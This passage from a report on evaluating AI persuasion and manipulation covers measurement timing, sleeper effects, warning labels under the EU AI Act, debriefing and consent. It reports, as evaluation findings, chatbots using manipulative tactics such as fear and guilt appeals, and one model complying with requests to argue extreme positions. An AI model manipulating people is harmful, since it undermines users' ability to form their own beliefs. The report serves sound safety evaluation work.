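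In Anthropic's 2024 study of persuasion, people rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. According to Noels and colleagues, arguments by Anthropic's strongest model at the time were about as persuasive as those by human writers. Anthropic left persuasion out of its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments that year because it thought the capability was not well enough understood. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

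Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have followed people for much longer. They took part in the study of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, and in the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured political attitudes after one month and after 5–10 months. These were research projects, not tests a model had to pass before release, and none of them randomly assigned participants to receive a warning.

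| Organisation | People tested | First measurement after exposure | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2025–2026) | 610 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 in nine studies | Same session | None reported |
| OpenAI (2024) | More than 3,800 | Same session | 1 week |
| Anthropic (2024) | Yes | Same session | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025–2026) | Thousands in each of several studies | Usually the same session | 2 weeks to 10 months in some studies |

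The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. It also commits them to monitoring after release, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they test. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

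If the law depends on outcomes, the timing of measurement matters. A test that ends on the first day could miss harm that appears later. It could also exaggerate harm, because effects can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, most of the AI's effect on their political attitudes had gone. Akbulut and colleagues look for effects well short of significant harm, partly because it would be wrong to inflict significant harm on participants, and partly because small harms to many people could add up to a large harm to society.

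### Dividing the work before and after release

Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. A six-month follow-up begun at the first report would have ended in May, three months after the company introduced the next model. Developers are unlikely to delay every release by half a year to measure an effect that may not exist, so they will get most evidence about delayed influence after they have decided whether to release the model.

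Late evidence can still be useful. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for highly manipulative models, partly because of the "lower velocity of harm" in the scenarios it considered. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but only if somebody is measuring it. The company's framework already lets staff revise their risk assessments in response to monitoring after release.

Before release, developers could run a short randomised experiment with a no-advice group and a truthful warning for half of the participants. The results, which could be ready within a couple of weeks, would show how much the model's advice changes people's beliefs that day and how much of that influence the warning removes. The influence removed by the warning is the most that could return if people forgot it, but the experiment can't show whether any would return.

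After the release, the developer would contact the same people again. Some of them, chosen at random beforehand, would give their opinion for the first time at that point. This could detect a sleeper effect from a single conversation if the study was large enough. The test requires four groups. With 610 people split evenly between them, it could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.45 standard deviations. With all 10,101 participants in the nine experiments, it could detect a change of at least about 0.11 standard deviations. A developer might therefore have to pool its participants with those of other companies, or rely on a public body to run the study.

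Neither experiment covers months of ordinary use. To study this, a developer or public body could recruit a standing panel of users who agree that their assistant's behaviour may vary. For example, one group's assistant might show its warning once, while another's repeats it whenever a subject comes up again. Researchers would survey small random samples of the panel during the year and everyone at the end.

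| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Short experiment before release | Influence on the day, and how much a warning reduces it | Whether influence decays, persists or grows |
| Follow-up of the same people after release | Delayed influence of one conversation, with and without a warning | Accumulation, or the effects of a newer model |
| Standing panel | Differences between versions of an assistant over months of ordinary use | Influence that all the versions share |

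If every version of the assistant favours lower speed limits, the whole panel may drift towards that view without any difference between the groups. To detect this, some members would need an assistant that declines to take a side, or no assistant at all. Panel members may also use other companies' chatbots, and people who volunteer to have their assistant altered are probably more relaxed about AI than most.

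A developer could use results from one model to help set the limits for the next. If follow-ups repeatedly found that discounted advice had 1.5 times as much influence after six weeks as on the first day, the developer could lower its limit for same-day influence by a third. It would have to keep checking that each new model's influence changes over time in the same way.

Ordinary monitoring after release cannot replace surveys. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists post-launch monitoring together with account enforcement. Such monitoring can detect misuse, but it does not show what honest users believe a month after they closed the chat.

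### Can a quicker measure stand in?

Developers would save a great deal of time if a first-day measurement could predict delayed influence, and immediate persuasion is the obvious candidate. The best evidence for it comes from the long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI systems were more persuasive than humans on the first day and still slightly more persuasive 5 to 10 months later, so immediate persuasion correctly predicted which of the two would be more persuasive at follow-up.

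The immediate effect was a poor guide to how much influence remained, since the effect on conspiracy beliefs faded much less than the effect on political attitudes. Immediate results could be especially misleading about warnings, because in the model with two fading curves even a strong warning makes almost no difference by six weeks. A developer that compared warnings only on the first day might choose the one whose advantage disappears fastest.

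Immediate changes in attitude may not even predict what people do the same day. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI instructed to provide information increased support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under other instructions. But it increased signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 under the other instructions. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05.

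That correlation is based on only 15 combinations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The method is a good one, though, and researchers could use it to check any proxy for delayed influence. They would measure the proxy on the first day and beliefs six weeks later, for dozens of models and warnings, then test whether the two were correlated across conditions.

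Evaluations could also use trust ratings as a measure of influence. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more also changed their conspiracy beliefs more, and trust might help predict how influence accumulates. But in the experiments on warnings, trust and influence each sometimes changed without the other, and Wu and colleagues argue that trust and confidence scores can't capture subtle changes in belief. Trust ratings are worth tracking in a panel study because trust may cause later influence, but they don't measure how much influence has already occurred.

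Developers also use simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person. They are cheap, put no participants at risk, and let a developer run thousands of conversations overnight. But they can be badly wrong about how people respond. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways. Real participants with personalised chatbots showed no significant change compared with those whose chatbots were not personalised. Akbulut and colleagues found that their chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, so simulations can also distort the AI's behaviour.

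Simulating delayed effects raises a more basic problem, because a language model does not, over six weeks, gradually forget where it read something. The simulation's designers would have to choose how quickly the simulated user forgets the advice and the warning, and that choice would largely determine the result. Researchers could use such a simulation to plan a study, as they could use the two fading curves, but it would not be evidence that people behave the same way.

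Finally, developers can count how often a model tries to manipulate, which helps them find models that will attempt things they shouldn't. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. But attempts are a weak guide to success. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the chatbot's responses contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it had only a goal, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people noticed them. If so, they are the kind of message that people discount, for which a same-day test is least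 able to rule out a later effect.

### Labels required by law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The disclosure must come no later than a person's first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content.

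These duties have a purpose even if labels never change a belief, since people may want to know whether they are talking to a machine. Their value as protection against persuasion is more doubtful. Labels that only name an AI as the author have mostly had little effect on how persuasive a text is, so there may be little protection that could fade. Where a label does reduce a text's influence, lawmakers who rely on it are assuming that the reduction lasts until people use what they read.

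The law requires the label before or alongside the content, which is an advantage because discounting cues in that position rarely led to a sleeper effect. But the resident will not have a single notice from the start of a conversation in front of her when her neighbour brings up the speed limit six weeks later. The law also exempts reviewed text, so if a campaigner checks an AI-written leaflet and takes responsibility for it, the resident may get the chatbot's figure with no label.

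Regulators could test the assumption by randomly assigning the label and measuring beliefs on the first day and several weeks later. They should examine both how much influence the label removes and how much remains among people who saw it. Suppose influence falls from 12 points to 4 without a label and from 6 to 2 with one. The label's benefit has shrunk from 6 points to 2, but only because the message itself has faded, and the label still halves its influence. If influence among people who saw the label instead rises from 6 points to 8, the label's protection has worn off and the message influences them more than it did at first, so a reminder might help.

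### Debriefing and false beliefs

An experiment on lasting influence could leave participants with lasting false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues reduced this risk by inventing the investment funds, supplements and charities in their studies, so nobody could later spend money on them. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check their understanding.

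Invented products are harder to use in a study that lasts for weeks. In the policy experiments, the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the invented charities, but nobody can enforce that rule for six weeks. Invented products also don't prevent every false belief, since someone might forget the name of a fund but keep the impression that risky funds are usually worth it.

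The safer choice is to pair true claims about minor subjects with a true warning about the chatbot. If the advice gains influence, people end up better informed. But results for harmless claims may not apply to the health and political advice that worries regulators most.

If researchers tell participants everything on the first day, the follow-up no longer measures the effect of the warning alone, but if they wait, participants go six weeks without a full explanation of the advice. Waiting is easy to justify when the claims are true and trivial, but hard when they are false and someone might act on them.

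An immediate debriefing may not be a complete remedy either. Like the editor's note in the experiments by Gruder and by Pratkanis and colleagues, it tells people that they should not have believed a message they have already taken in. In those experiments, agreement with the article still rose over the following weeks. A quiz on the day can show whether people understood the debriefing but not whether they will remember it. Researchers who have used false claims should therefore contact participants again, check what they believe and repeat the correction if necessary. With a comparison group who never saw the claims, this check would also test for the sleeper effect without exposing anyone to more false claims.

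### Consent and chat logs

A standing panel would need records of what the assistant told people, because surveys alone can't show how often someone came across a particular claim. Chat logs contain details about health, money and relationships, often including other people's. Linking the logs to surveys would also show which arguments change which people's minds, and that information is as valuable to anyone who wants to manipulate those people as it is to researchers.

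Agreeing to a chatbot's terms of service is not enough consent for linking the two kinds of data. Researchers should ask for separate permission and let people withdraw it without losing access to the assistant. They could also avoid reading most of the conversations by having software count how often each person received advice on the speed limit and what position it took, and pass on only those counts.

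Asking for consent can interfere with the experiment, because telling participants that some assistants will be slanted also warns them. Researchers could instead say in advance that the assistant's answers will vary in ways they can't describe until the end, and that some people might object to them. Afterwards, they would explain the differences and ask again for permission to use the data. Everyone would receive the same form, so the comparison between groups would remain fair, though all the participants might be more suspicious than ordinary users.

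Some people will refuse to share their logs, perhaps more often if their assistant was slanted. The main comparison should therefore use the surveys of everyone in each group, and the logs should be supporting evidence about what people had read.

Researchers should also limit which AI behaviours they assign to participants. It is reasonable to compare behaviours that a developer is choosing between, such as two ways of showing a warning, but not to give someone a deceptive assistant for a year. A Google DeepMind ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. A panel study that ran for months on a commercial product would give the company more reason to play down a bad result, so an outside body should be able to see the interim data and stop the study.
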